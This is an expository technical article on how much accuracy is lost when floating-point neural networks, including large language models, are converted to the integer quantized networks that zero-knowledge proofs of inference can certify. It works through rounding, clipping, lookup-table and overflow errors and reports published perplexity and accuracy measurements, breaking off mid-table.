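# Accuracy loss between floating-point models and the quantized versions that can be proved

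## What is proved, and about which network

A proof of inference is a cryptographic certificate that a particular neural network, given a particular input, produces a particular output. The party that runs the network makes the certificate, and anyone else can check it without repeating the computation and, in many systems, without seeing the network's weights (the numbers set by training). Nearly all such proofs are about networks that compute with whole numbers, but the networks people train, test and usually serve use floating point, a format that approximates real numbers to a limited number of digits. Converting a floating-point network to whole numbers means rounding its weights and every intermediate value, which sometimes changes its answers. Anyone who relies on a proof needs to know how much the two networks' answers differ, because the test scores attached to a model's name usually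 come from its floating-point version.

The demand for proofs comes from hosted AI services, whose customers send a prompt and get text back but cannot see the machine that produced it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that a provider may serve a smaller model than the one it advertises, or one with lower-precision weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service may substitute another model to save money, and that an attacker may tamper with the reply on its way to the user. The provider is called the *prover* and the customer the *verifier*, though an auditor can also be the verifier.

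In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) proved inference for a full-resolution image classifier. They write the claim as y = f(x; w), where x is the input, w the weights, which may stay hidden, and y the output. An honest prover can always produce a certificate that passes, while a prover with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of producing one for a false claim. The certificate is much smaller than the computation, and in a zero-knowledge system it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals. Some current systems are not zero-knowledge. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes one such prover for language models of about 32 billion parameters and calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client reconstruct every weight, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

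Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. *zkComposer* (2026), one of several attempts to speed up provers, reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments) that the same machine could generate in a tenth of a second. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype is much faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its speed on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, as about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, with about 17 seconds to check the proof of a 1,024-token request. FlashProve's GPU cost is still roughly 72 times that of ordinary serving.

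### What the commitment binds

Proving that y = f(x; w) would be of little use if the prover could choose new weights w for every question, because a dishonest prover could look for weights that produce whatever answer it wanted. So the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. Kang and colleagues use a hash of the weights, and larger systems build a tree of hashes. To swap the weights later, the provider would have to find a second set with the same hash, which is computationally infeasible. The provider computes the commitment once per model, which takes about 39 minutes for Maverick, according to Pogorelec, and then covers roughly 16 million requests.

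A commitment binds the provider to particular numbers but doesn't show whether they came from careful training and rounding. In Sable the committed weights are integers from −127 to 127. A second published value fixes the shifts, biases and tables that the network applies to them, because a server that could choose its own tables could change the function without changing the weights. Solberg requires a public registry, rather than the server, to supply both values. An open model requires little trust in the registry, because anyone can run the published quantization program on the public checkpoint (the saved file of trained weights) and compare the result. Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model.

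### Why proofs use integers modulo a prime

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Addition and multiplication keep only the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2 and 5 × 4 gives 6.

This arithmetic lets the verifier check the computation without redoing it. The prover expresses the computation as polynomial equations, and the verifier tests them at random points. Over a field, two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a false equation passes a random test with probability at most d divided by the number of elements the point is drawn from. Sable uses a version of this test called the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point. It draws its random points from an enlarged field with about 2^124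 elements. The verifier has to test for exact equality, so real numbers wouldn't work even though they also form a field, because computers don't store them exactly.

Because the proof uses remainders modulo a prime p, a prover can substitute a wrong value and still pass if some quantity in the network outgrows p. Modulo 7, for example, 9 equals 2. Sable's prime is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which fits without much room to spare. The field therefore limits how many digits the network can carry without extra computation. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, note that the product of two integers wider than 16 bits can overflow a field of this size. Each value then has to occupy several field elements, and the computation needed for the proof rises sharply.

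Floating-point arithmetic fits this setting badly. A floating-point number has a sign, a string of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023), which concerns proofs about the pooling of crowdsourced answers, goes through what adding two of them involves. The prover has to

- align the operands, by rescaling the one with the larger exponent,
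- add them,
- normalize the sum, which moves the point back to its standard place,
- round off the digits that no longer fit.

Only the addition itself is a native field operation. The other steps need comparisons or access to individual binary digits, but field elements have no natural size (modulo 7, the number 6 is also −1), and equations can't access their digits directly. The prover has to supply the digits as extra values and prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. A comparison therefore takes a number of gates proportional to the word length, while a field multiplication takes one. A language model performs billions of multiplications and additions for each token.

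Yoon and colleagues estimated the difference for a single input token and the seven large matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 48 such blocks. Proving the products over integers took 95 seconds. They estimate that an existing circuit for floating-point arithmetic would take 34 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long. They extrapolated the 34 hours from proofs of eight output columns of each matrix, and the two timings come from different proof implementations, so the number format may not account for the whole ratio. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the floating-point proof would take more than three hours per token for one of the 48 blocks.

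### Quantization

The way out is to prove a network that never leaves the integers. Quantization replaces a real number x with a whole number q that counts steps of a fixed size s, the *scale*:

q = clip(round(x / s))

Multiplying q by the scale s gives the restored value s · q. The clip keeps q within the range that b bits can hold, usually −127 to 127 for 8 bits. A common choice for the scale, also used by Yoon and colleagues, is the largest magnitude in the array divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, so that the largest number just fits.

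Suppose the largest weight in a matrix has magnitude 2.54. With 8 bits, the scale is 2.54 / 127 = 0.02. A weight of 0.737 becomes 0.737 / 0.02 = 36.85, which rounds to 37, and the restored value is 37 × 0.02 = 0.74. The error is 0.003, and for any weight in the matrix it is at most half a step, or 0.01.

Weights are fixed, so their largest magnitude is known. Activations, the intermediate values that the network computes, vary with the input, so their scale is usually chosen from sample inputs and then kept. If an activation with the scale 0.02 later comes out at 3.10, the formula gives 155, the clip cuts this to 127, and the restored value is 2.54, an error of 0.56. Sable avoids this for many of its activations by setting the scale of each row to the smallest power of two at which the whole row fits. It proves that choice along with everything else.

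The weight above is stored as 37, and an activation of 1.31 with scale 0.05 is stored as 26. Their integer product is 962, in units of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so it represents 0.962, against a true product of about 0.965. A matrix product adds up thousands of such integers exactly, then the network rescales the sum once to bring it back to a few bits, rounding again. Kang and colleagues approximate the rescaling factor by a fraction of two integers, while Solberg uses powers of two, so rescaling only requires dropping binary digits with rounding. For functions that are not sums and products, such as the exponential, the network reads the answer from a lookup table, a fixed list of input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair used is on the list.

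### The ideal function, the floating-point model and the quantized network

People speak of "the model", but at least three different functions go by that name.

The *ideal function* is the function that the architecture's formulas and trained weights define over the real numbers, without rounding. Nobody runs it, but it is a useful reference point, mainly for mathematical bounds on error.

The *floating-point model* is the network as trained and usually served, in a format such as FP32 (32 bits per number) or BF16 (16 bits, of which only about eight hold significant digits). It rounds constantly, so its output depends on the order of operations. A machine that rounds every sum to BF16 computes (256 + 1) + 1 as 256, because 257 has no BF16 representation and rounds down, but 256 + (1 + 1) as 258. Servers change the order of additions depending on the number of GPUs and how many requests they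 process at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) shows that model performance is sensitive to such settings even when the model always takes its most probable next token (greedy decoding). The project's web page, *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), reports swings of about 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16. The floating-point model is therefore a family of functions, one for each way of serving it, and any comparison with a quantized model uses only one of them.

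The *quantized network* is the version whose weights and intermediate values are whole numbers with scales. It is strictly a single function. Sable's definition specifies how to resolve every rounding, tie and sampling decision, so different machines must produce the same tokens. In this respect, the quantized network is better defined than the floating-point model it approximates. It can also be more than one conversion away from the trained weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve starts from a third party's 4-bit release of Maverick and turns that into an integer function.

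The literature often fails to distinguish the ideal function, the floating-point model and the quantized network. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that verifiable inference certifies a prediction as "exactly the output produced by the specified model". This is true of the quantized network but not of the network whose test scores the provider has published, which a reader may naturally take to be the specified model. Yoon and colleagues distinguish the quantized network, but their "real-valued" original covers both the ideal function and the floating-point model. Song (2026) is more explicit in *FlashProve-Next*, writing that "the surrogate is not what runs", where the surrogate is the integer version.

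### The proved statement

Write C for the published commitment and Q for the quantized network, including its scales and tables. A proof of inference then establishes the following:

There are weights W such that C is a commitment to W, and Q(W, x) = y.

Strictly, the prover must know such weights, not just show that they exist. For a language model, the statement covers slightly more. In Sable, x is a prompt and y is the whole reply, and the statement also covers the sampling rule, the source of randomness and the stopping rule. Without the stopping rule, a server could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof.

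The floating-point model does not appear in the proved statement, where W stands for the integer weights, Q for the integer function, and y for that function's output. Retraining or deleting the original model would not affect whether the statement is true. Solberg says outright that the BF16 checkpoint "plays no role in it", and that anyone who deploys the system therefore has to report the integer function's accuracy separately. The same substitution appears in proofs about training, where *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on "an integer-quantized copy of the weights". Song instead proposes a statement about the native floating-point computation, with tolerances for rounding, but this gives up exactness.

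Comparing the two networks takes more than one measure. *Accuracy loss* is the floating-point model's score on a labelled test set minus the quantized network's score. *Output divergence* is the distance between the two networks' outputs on the same input, measured, for example, by the largest difference between corresponding scores. *Agreement* is the share of inputs on which both networks make the same decision, right or wrong. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of encyclopedia text, Solberg found that Sable's integer function and the BF16 model choose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. At about one position in seven, therefore, the greedy token that a Sable proof can certify differs from the BF16 model's choice.

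The two remaining questions are how much the networks differ in their test scores and individual answers, and what we can conclude about the floating-point model from a valid proof about the quantized network.

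## Where the two networks come to differ

Quantization rounds a network's weights once, before the network is used. For each input, the quantized network then rounds the activations, clips those outside the expected range, rescales every sum of products and looks up nonlinear functions in tables. Extra bits reduce most of the resulting errors but not the error from clipping, and they make it more likely that a number becomes too large for the proof system's finite field.

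### Rounding, in a neuron with two inputs

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. With weights 0.40 and −0.80 and inputs 1.25 and 0.60, the exact sum is 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02.

With 4 fractional bits, one unit is s = 1/16. The weights are 6.4 and −12.8 units, which round to 6 and −13. The inputs are 20 units, which needs no rounding, and 9.6, which rounds to 10. The integer sum is 6 × 20 − 13 × 10 = −10, in units of 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256, so the quantized neuron gives a negative result, −10/256 or about −0.039, where the floating-point neuron gives a positive one, 0.02. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the quantized neuron would output 0 and the floating-point neuron would still output 0.02.

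Rounding only the weights would give about −0.019, and rounding only the inputs would give exactly 0. Rounding changed no single number by more than 0.025, but two much larger products nearly cancel in the exact sum, and their rounding errors don't cancel.

The largest possible error follows from multiplying out. Let rounding change a weight w by δ and an input x by ε, each at most s/2 in size. Then

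(w + δ)(x + ε) − wx = wε + xδ + δε,

which is at most (|w| + |x|) · s/2 + s²/4 in size. Adding this up over all the inputs gives the bound for a dot product:

error ≤ Σᵢ [(|wᵢ| + |xᵢ|) · s/2 + s²/4].

For this neuron the four magnitudes add up to 3.05, so the bound is 3.05 · s/2 + s²/2.

| Fractional bits | Integer sum | Value | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 × 20 − 13 × 10 = −10 | −0.0391 | 0.0591 | 0.0973 |
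| 5 | 13 × 40 − 26 × 19 = 26 | 0.0254 | 0.0054 | 0.0481 |
| 6 | 26 × 80 − 51 × 38 = 142 | 0.0347 | 0.0147 | 0.0240 |
| 8 | 102 × 320 − 205 × 154 = 1,070 | 0.0163 | 0.0037 | 0.0060 |
| 12 | 1,638 × 5,120 − 3,277 × 2,458 = 331,694 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

The bound roughly halves with each extra bit, but the actual error varies irregularly. It is smaller here with 5 bits than with 6 because the rounding errors happen to offset each other. With 7 or more bits, the bound is below 0.02, so the sign is certain to be right.

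*Bionetta* (2025), a report on a proof system meant to run on phones, proves a similar bound for a single product. This bound is at least twice as large because it allows each rounding to be off by up to a whole unit.

The bound grows with the step, the number of terms and the magnitudes of weights and inputs. If weights and activations have separate scales, the weight's magnitude multiplies the activation's rounding error and vice versa. A large activation therefore magnifies the rounding error of the weight it meets. It also widens the range that the activation scale must cover, which makes the step larger for every other activation.

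Yoon and colleagues measured the combined effect on nine matrix products in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The error was 68% of the size of the correct result with 8 bits for both weights and activations, 1.2% with 12 bits and 0.07% with 16. Four extra bits make the step about 16 times finer. The error fell by a similar factor, 17, from 12 to 16 bits, but it fell 56-fold from 8 to 12. A few very large activations probably made the step so wide at 8 bits that many ordinary values rounded to zero. These errors all shift values towards zero, so they average out less well than ordinary rounding errors.

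### Clipping

Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, but clipping has no such limit. If M is the largest magnitude the integers can represent and an activation x exceeds it, clipping reduces the activation's magnitude by |x| − M. If the sample inputs used to set the neuron's scale never exceeded 1.00, the network clips the input 1.25 to 1.00, and the sum becomes 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 even if every other step is exact. The error is the weight times the excess, 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, and adding fractional bits does not reduce it.

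A wider range prevents clipping but makes the step coarser. By default, Yoon and colleagues set M to the largest magnitude that appears in eight passages of WikiText-2, then keep it for all later text, including C4, a collection of web pages. Values from other text may fall outside that range. Their software can also set M at a percentile of the sample, which clips the few values beyond it to give the rest a finer step.

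### Rescaling

With 8 fractional bits, the neuron's integer sum is 1,070, in units of 1/65,536. Before the next layer, the network converts the sum back to units of 1/256 by dividing it by 256, which gives 4.18, and rounding to 4 units, or 0.0156. This rounding adds an error of at most half the new unit, about 0.002, however large the sum is.

Without rescaling, the product of two numbers has as many fractional digits as both numbers combined. *Bionetta* gives the example of raising a number with 80 fractional bits to the fifth power. The result would have 400 fractional bits, more than the 254-bit field can hold, so the circuit has to drop digits along the way. An older tool, keras2circom, does not solve this problem, so it can scale each weight by a factor of at most about 10^(76/ℓ) in a network of ℓ layers. At 30 layers the limit is about 340, or between 8 and 9 fractional bits.

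When the scales are not powers of two, the rescaling factor is approximate. If x and y have scales S_x and S_y and the result needs scale S_z, the exact factor is S_x · S_y / S_z. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues replace it with the nearest fraction C₁/C₂ of two integers of limited size. A fraction that is 0.1% too high makes every output of the layer 0.1% too high before rounding, and averaging doesn't remove an error that always has the same sign. Kang and colleagues used small integers in their fractions to speed up the proof and reported a slight drop in accuracy.

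The circuit also rounds down instead of to the nearest integer. With 12 fractional bits, the neuron's sum rescales to 80.98, which becomes 80 instead of 81. Rounding down can lower a result by almost a whole unit, and lowers it by about half a unit on average.

Each rounding also adds proving time, because the prover has to show that the exact value lies within half a unit of the integer it supplies. Qu and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring roundings where they can. Dividing 5 by 4 in two halvings gives 2.5, rounded up to 3, then 1.5, rounded up to 2. A single division gives 1.25, which rounds to 1. They prove that merging never increases the error of a step, because the merged result is the integer nearest to the exact value. In the attention layers, merging removes nearly 30% of the roundings. The guarantee covers each merged step but not the network's final output, where two errors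 can still cancel by chance.

### Lookup tables

A B-bit table has 2^B entries. Spread evenly over a range from a to b, they leave 2^B − 1 gaps, so the step between neighbouring inputs is

h = (b − a) / (2^B − 1).

The quantized network rounds each input to the nearest table entry, which shifts it by at most h/2, where h is the step between entries. For a smooth function f and a small step, the output error is at most about |f′(x)| · h/2, plus the rounding of the stored output. The error can be larger when the input range is wider, the table is smaller or the function is steeper.

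Softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, needs the exponential function. Yoon and colleagues tabulate it from −20 to 0. With 16 bits, the step is 0.0003 and the error is at most 0.015%. With 8 bits, the step is 0.078 and the error can reach 4%. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses 16-bit tables over ranges such as −8 to 8. Wang measured mean errors of 0.00004 for GELU and 0.00007 for SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

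Inputs outside the table's range are clamped to the nearest end of the range. This is harmless for the exponential, because any input below −20 should give almost zero. But GELU returns large positive inputs nearly unchanged, so a GELU table that ends at 8 would return 8 for an input of 12.

The function 1/√x causes the most trouble. Language models normalize a vector of activations by multiplying it by 1/√x, where x is the mean of the squared activations. The slope of 1/√x is −1/(2x^(3/2)), so the curve gets steeper without limit as x approaches zero. Rounding x to the nearest multiple of a step h changes it by up to h/2, which gives a relative error in 1/√x of up to about h/(4x). With a step of 1, that is 0.0025% at x = 10,000 but about 25% at x = 1.

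The approximation fails for inputs smaller than half a step. The correct result for x = 0.3 is 1.83, but a step of 1 rounds the input to zero, where the function is infinite. Models usually add a small constant to x to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.000001, the entry for zero is 1,000, more than 500 times the correct result.

In one normalization layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found that the inputs ranged from 0 to 65,461. A 16-bit table over that range has a step of 0.9989, so most inputs were rounded to zero. Tables like this one ruin the predictions of several large models. A 24-bit table has a step of 0.0039 but 256 times as many entries. Wang reports a mean relative error of only 0.003% for a 16-bit table of the same function, measured at sampled points. That average depends on the table's range and on how many sampled points lie near zero.

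Evenly spaced entries aren't the only option. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) joins the entries for reciprocal square roots with straight segments. For a smooth function, halving the step then cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half. Qu and colleagues use no table for square roots. The prover supplies the root q_y of an integer q_x and shows that

(2q_y − 1)² ≤ 4q_x ≤ (2q_y + 1)² − 1,

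which holds exactly when q_y is the root rounded to the nearest integer. Small values remain delicate even so, since half a unit is a large share of a root that is only a few units long.

### Overflow

In the field with p = 9,967, which *Bionetta* uses for its examples, the upper part stands for negative numbers, so −10 becomes 9,957.

In this small field, the neuron with 8 fractional bits still works. Its two products, 32,640 and 31,570, are both too large and leave remainders of 2,739 and 1,669, but the difference between the remainders is still the correct 1,070. Overflow in intermediate steps does not affect additions and multiplications as long as the final result fits. The more precise version, with 12 fractional bits, gives a worse answer because its final result, 331,694, is too large. The remainder is 2,783, which decodes to 0.00017 instead of 0.0198.

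A sum of N products of signed b-bit integers can reach N · 2^(2b−2), so the risk of overflow grows with the number of inputs and, much faster, with the number of bits. The matrices in Qwen2.5-14B have at least 5,120 inputs per output, so with 16-bit integers a sum could reach about 2^42, far more than a 31-bit field can hold.

*Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), a study of brain-inspired chips, reports that adding up products of 8-bit numbers in 16-bit registers caused overflow that cut a network's accuracy on the ImageNet image collection to below 2%. The values there wrap around modulo a power of two instead of a prime, but they become just as meaningless.

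Proof systems guard against overflow with range proofs, which show that a value lies between two limits. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this by looking the value up in a table of all the allowed integers. In a well-designed system, if an honest computation leaves the range, the prover cannot produce a valid proof. The exception is a quantized network defined to clip such values, in which case the proof is valid but the output contains a clipping error.

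### Static, dynamic and shared scales

A *static* scale is the same for every input, while the network computes a *dynamic* scale from the values it is about to round. Suppose the activations for one token reach 100 and those for the next reach only 1. A static 8-bit scale that covers both is 100/127 = 0.79, so every activation below 0.39 in magnitude rounds to zero, including many of the second token's. A dynamic scale for the second token would be 1/127, a hundred times finer, and would not clip anything.

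Yoon and colleagues compared static and dynamic scales on nine language models, keeping the nonlinear functions exact. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual token, so lower is better. With 12-bit weights and activations, giving each token its own dynamic scale lowered perplexity in 17 of 18 combinations of model and text collection. For Llama-3.1-8B on C4, perplexity fell from 17.30 to 9.13, almost the BF16 model's 9.12. With 16 bits, every choice of scale came within about 1.2% of the BF16 model. All tokens shared the static scale, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting to the input from the effect of giving each token its own scale.

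Static scales are still better suited to proofs, because the rescaling constants and tables can be public and the same for every input. With a dynamic scale, the prover has to show that the scale matches the largest activation, which takes a comparison for each value, and then rescale by a number that changes with the input. Sable's row scales are dynamic, but they are restricted to powers of two, which keeps the work of rescaling low.

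A scale can also be shared by a whole weight matrix or set separately for each column. Suppose the largest absolute value is 2.54 in one column and 0.127 in another. A shared 8-bit scale of 0.02 leaves the second column 13 possible integer values, from −6 to 6, while a scale of its own would give it 255. Still, *Certified but Private* describes a single scale for a layer's matrices and tensors as typical.

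Integers can be added directly only if they have the same scale, which is one reason to use a single scale for all of a neuron's inputs. If each input had its own, the prover would have to rescale every product before adding it, instead of rescaling the sum once. A separate scale for each weight column avoids this problem, since each column produces its own output, but every output then needs its own rescaling constant. Shared scales also let layers share lookup tables. Kang and colleagues note that with different scale factors, a naive implementation would need a different table for each layer, with high overhead, so they use the same divisor b across layers.

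A scale restricted to powers of two can be almost twice as large as necessary. In the GPT-2 Small measurements, the restriction raised the error from 1.2% to 2.3% with 12 bits and from 0.07% to 0.10% with 16 bits.

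## Measured loss of accuracy and perplexity

Published measurements range from no detectable loss to complete failure. Image classifiers have typically lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some quantized language models predict text almost as well as the originals, while others with the same nominal number of bits produce nonsense. The difference usually depends on how a system sets its scales and on a few places in the network that need far more precision than the rest.

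### Image classifiers and mixed benchmarks

Early work focused on convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters over them. ZEN and zkCNN, both from 2021, produced proofs for such networks. In 2022, Kang and colleagues extended the approach to full-resolution photographs with a proof for MobileNetV2, with a slight loss of accuracy.

*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) measured an accuracy loss of 0.8 percentage points for each of two classifiers. It used EZKL, a toolkit that converts trained networks into provable circuits, with a scale of 1/4,096. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, fell from 68.7% to 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Tiny-ViT, which has the transformer architecture that language models also use, fell from 72.2% to 71.4% on ImageNet.

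Maheri and colleagues also removed half of each network's weights to reduce the computation needed for the proofs. The pruned and quantized networks scored 67.2% and 70.7%, each 1.5 points below the original floating-point model. Pruning and quantization together therefore lost about twice as much accuracy as quantization alone. With only a quarter of the weights removed, the quantized ResNet-20 scored 68.1%, slightly more than without pruning. Maheri and colleagues suggest that this is because pruning keeps the larger weights, which are less affected by rounding. But the gain is only 20 of the 10,000 test images, so it could easily be chance.

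Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) covered more kinds of model in *ZKTorch*, mainly from MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite. They quantized GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to 12 bits and the other models to 10 bits.

| Model | Test | Floating point | Quantized | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, accuracy | 68.7% | 67.9% | Maheri and colleagues |
| Tiny-ViT | ImageNet, accuracy | 72.2% | 71.4% | Maheri and colleagues |
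| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, accuracy | 76.46% | 76.04% | Chen and colleagues |
| BERT | Question answering, F1 score | 90.87% | 90.10% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-J | Summarization, ROUGE-1 score | 42.99 | 43.47 | Chen and colleagues |
| RetinaNet | Object detection, mean average precision | 0.3757 | 0.3753 | Chen and colleagues |
| 3D-UNet | Outlining kidneys and tumours in scans, mean accuracy | 86.17% | 86.18% | Chen and colleagues |
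| RNNT | Speech recognition, word error rate (lower is better) | 7.45% | 7.49% | Chen and colleagues |

GPT-J appears to improve by half a point, although rounding is unlikely to make a model better at summarizing. The floating-point column for the MLPerf models lists the benchmark's reference scores, so some of the differences may come from the test set-up. Because the half-point gain is unexplained, losses of similar size, such as ResNet-50's 0.42 points, are hard to attribute to quantization.

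Almost none of the outputs behind these scores had a proof. ZKTorch took 6,271 seconds to prove one image through ResNet-50, so proving the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set would take about ten years. Its proof of BERT covered one token and its proof of GPT-J covered two, too few to score question answering or summarization. EZKL needed 564 seconds per image for ResNet-20, so the CIFAR-100 test set would take 65 days. The scores must therefore come from running the quantized arithmetic without making proofs. This is a sound way to measure accuracy as long as the unproved run produces exactly the same integers as the circuit.

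### Nine language models in simulation

Yoon and colleagues made the broadest comparison for language models. It covers nine models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL; TinyLlama-1.1B; Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters; and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts.

Yoon and colleagues simulated the quantized networks. Their software rounds each number to the nearest value that the integers could represent, converts it back to floating point and continues with ordinary GPU operations. This makes it easy to test widths such as 12 bits, for which GPUs have no integer arithmetic. To check the method, they compared it with true integer arithmetic on the nine GPT-2 Small matrix products whose rounding errors they had measured. The results differed by less than one part in a million when the simulation ran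 in FP32, and by about 0.2% when it ran in BF16.

The BF16 simulation is accurate enough to detect a large loss. At 16 bits, though, its own error was 0.17%, more than double the 0.07% error from the quantization it was simulating. Changes in perplexity of a few tenths of a percent at 16 bits may therefore come from the simulation.

Some parts of the network never reach low precision in these tests. Yoon and colleagues kept 24 bits for the embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens, and for the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. They left several other steps in floating point:

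- the products of queries and keys that give the attention scores, and the weighted sums that follow,
- the rotation that encodes each token's position,
- the means inside the normalization layers,
- the selection of experts in Qwen3.

The network's final scores also keep their full precision. A real proof has to express all of this in integers, so a provable network with the same label could perform worse than the simulated one.

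None of the perplexities below come from proved outputs. Yoon and colleagues generated proofs with DeepProve only to measure the resources that proving requires. They proved GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large in full, on contexts of up to 32 tokens. The larger models needed too much memory to prove in full.

### Weights tolerate 8 bits and activations do not

In their first experiments, Yoon and colleagues kept every nonlinear function exact and varied one bit-width at a time. They report the quantized network's perplexity divided by the BF16 model's. A ratio of 10 means that, on geometric average, the quantized network gives the actual next token a tenth of the probability the BF16 model gives it.

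The ratio stayed below about 1.2 for all the models with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but exceeded 10 for most of them with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to bring the ratio close to 1. The pattern was the same on WikiText-2 and C4, and larger models were not consistently more or less sensitive.

Using fewer bits also did little to speed up proving. Proving GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens took 104 seconds with 16-bit weights and activations, 103 seconds with 8-bit weights and 106 seconds with 8-bit activations. A field multiplication takes the same time whether the number in it is 3 or 30,000, as long as the results fit in the field. There is therefore no reason to accept the losses of 8-bit activations when the prover uses a large field, though they may be necessary in a 31-bit field to avoid overflow.

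### How one lookup table ruins a model

Yoon and colleagues kept weights and activations at 16 bits and replaced the nonlinear functions with lookup tables. Their WikiText-2 ratios are below, this time relative to the same 16-bit network with exact functions.

| Model | 8-bit tables | 12-bit tables | 16-bit tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,866 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3,214 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
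| GPT-2 XL | 704 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | over 10,000 | 2,356 | 3.073 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | over 10,000 | 125.5 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 10,000 | 5,255 | 1,497 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 10,000 | 1,248 | 1,127 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | over 10,000 | 148 | 131 |

Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of about 6 on this text, so a ratio of 1,127 means a perplexity near 6,700. A uniform random choice among 6,700 tokens would have about the same perplexity.

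Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, works with 12-bit tables and the smaller TinyLlama doesn't. GPT-2 is an older design that subtracts the mean of the activations when normalizing them, while the six newer models only divide by the root mean square. Whatever the exact cause, a table that works for GPT-2 may fail for a current model, and the published accuracy figures for many proof systems cover only GPT-2.

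To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues tested the tables one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B's ratio was still 1,127 when the reciprocal square root in the normalization layers used a 16-bit table and every other function was exact. The ratio was 0.999 when that function was exact and all the others used 16-bit tables. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B behaved the same way.

The normalization table in Qwen2.5-7B rounded 66% of its inputs to zero because its steps of about 1 are too coarse near zero. Each input comes from one token's activations, so two thirds of the tokens at that layer received the same scaling factor, regardless of how large their activations were. A single token with very large activations can widen the table's range, and therefore its steps, for every other token.

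A 24-bit table over the same range mapped none of the sampled inputs to zero. With 24 bits for these tables and 16 for the rest, the ratios on WikiText-2 fell to 1.0002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.9987 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9997 for Qwen2.5-14B and 1.0014 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On C4 they were all between 0.990 and 1.003. Yoon and colleagues had set the ranges on WikiText-2, so the repair also works on a kind of text they didn't use for calibration.

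Qwen3-30B-A3B failed because of an interaction between two sets of tables. Its 16-bit normalization tables raised perplexity by 4% on their own. The model also normalizes the queries and keys inside its attention layers, and the tables for that step raised perplexity by 0.08% on their own. With all the tables in place, perplexity rose by a factor of 131, but making either of these two normalizations exact reduced that factor to 1.04 or less. Testing each operation separately is therefore not enough to show that a quantized network works.

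The larger table takes up 64 MiB instead of 256 KiB, and the prover's work grows with the number of entries. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged GPT-2 Small's tables for GELU and the exponential from 16 to 24 bits, proving time rose from 103 to 266 seconds. They therefore recommend 24 bits only for the normalization tables.

They also tested the repaired networks on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy, which has 2,376 questions on basic science, and MMLU, which has 14,042 on 57 subjects. With 16-bit weights and activations, accuracy stayed close to that of the BF16 models. With 12 bits, the results varied by model, and Llama-3.1-8B lost the most.

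### Why ordinary serving gets away with 8 bits

The failure of 8-bit activations is surprising because commercial services use them routinely. In 2025, Eldar Kurtic and colleagues found 8-bit weights and activations nearly lossless in ordinary serving. Both results can be true because 8-bit methods can differ in how the software chooses the scales and which operations it rounds.

Ordinary serving software can compute a new scale for every token, at almost no cost. By default, Yoon and colleagues used one static scale for all tokens, because that is easier to prove. Their comparison of the two methods, with exact nonlinear functions, gave these perplexities on C4:

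| Model | 12 bits, static scales | 12 bits, a scale for each token | 16 bits, static scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19.70 | 19.75 | 19.70 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 15.32 | 12.15 | 12.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.72 | 13.40 | 13.39 |
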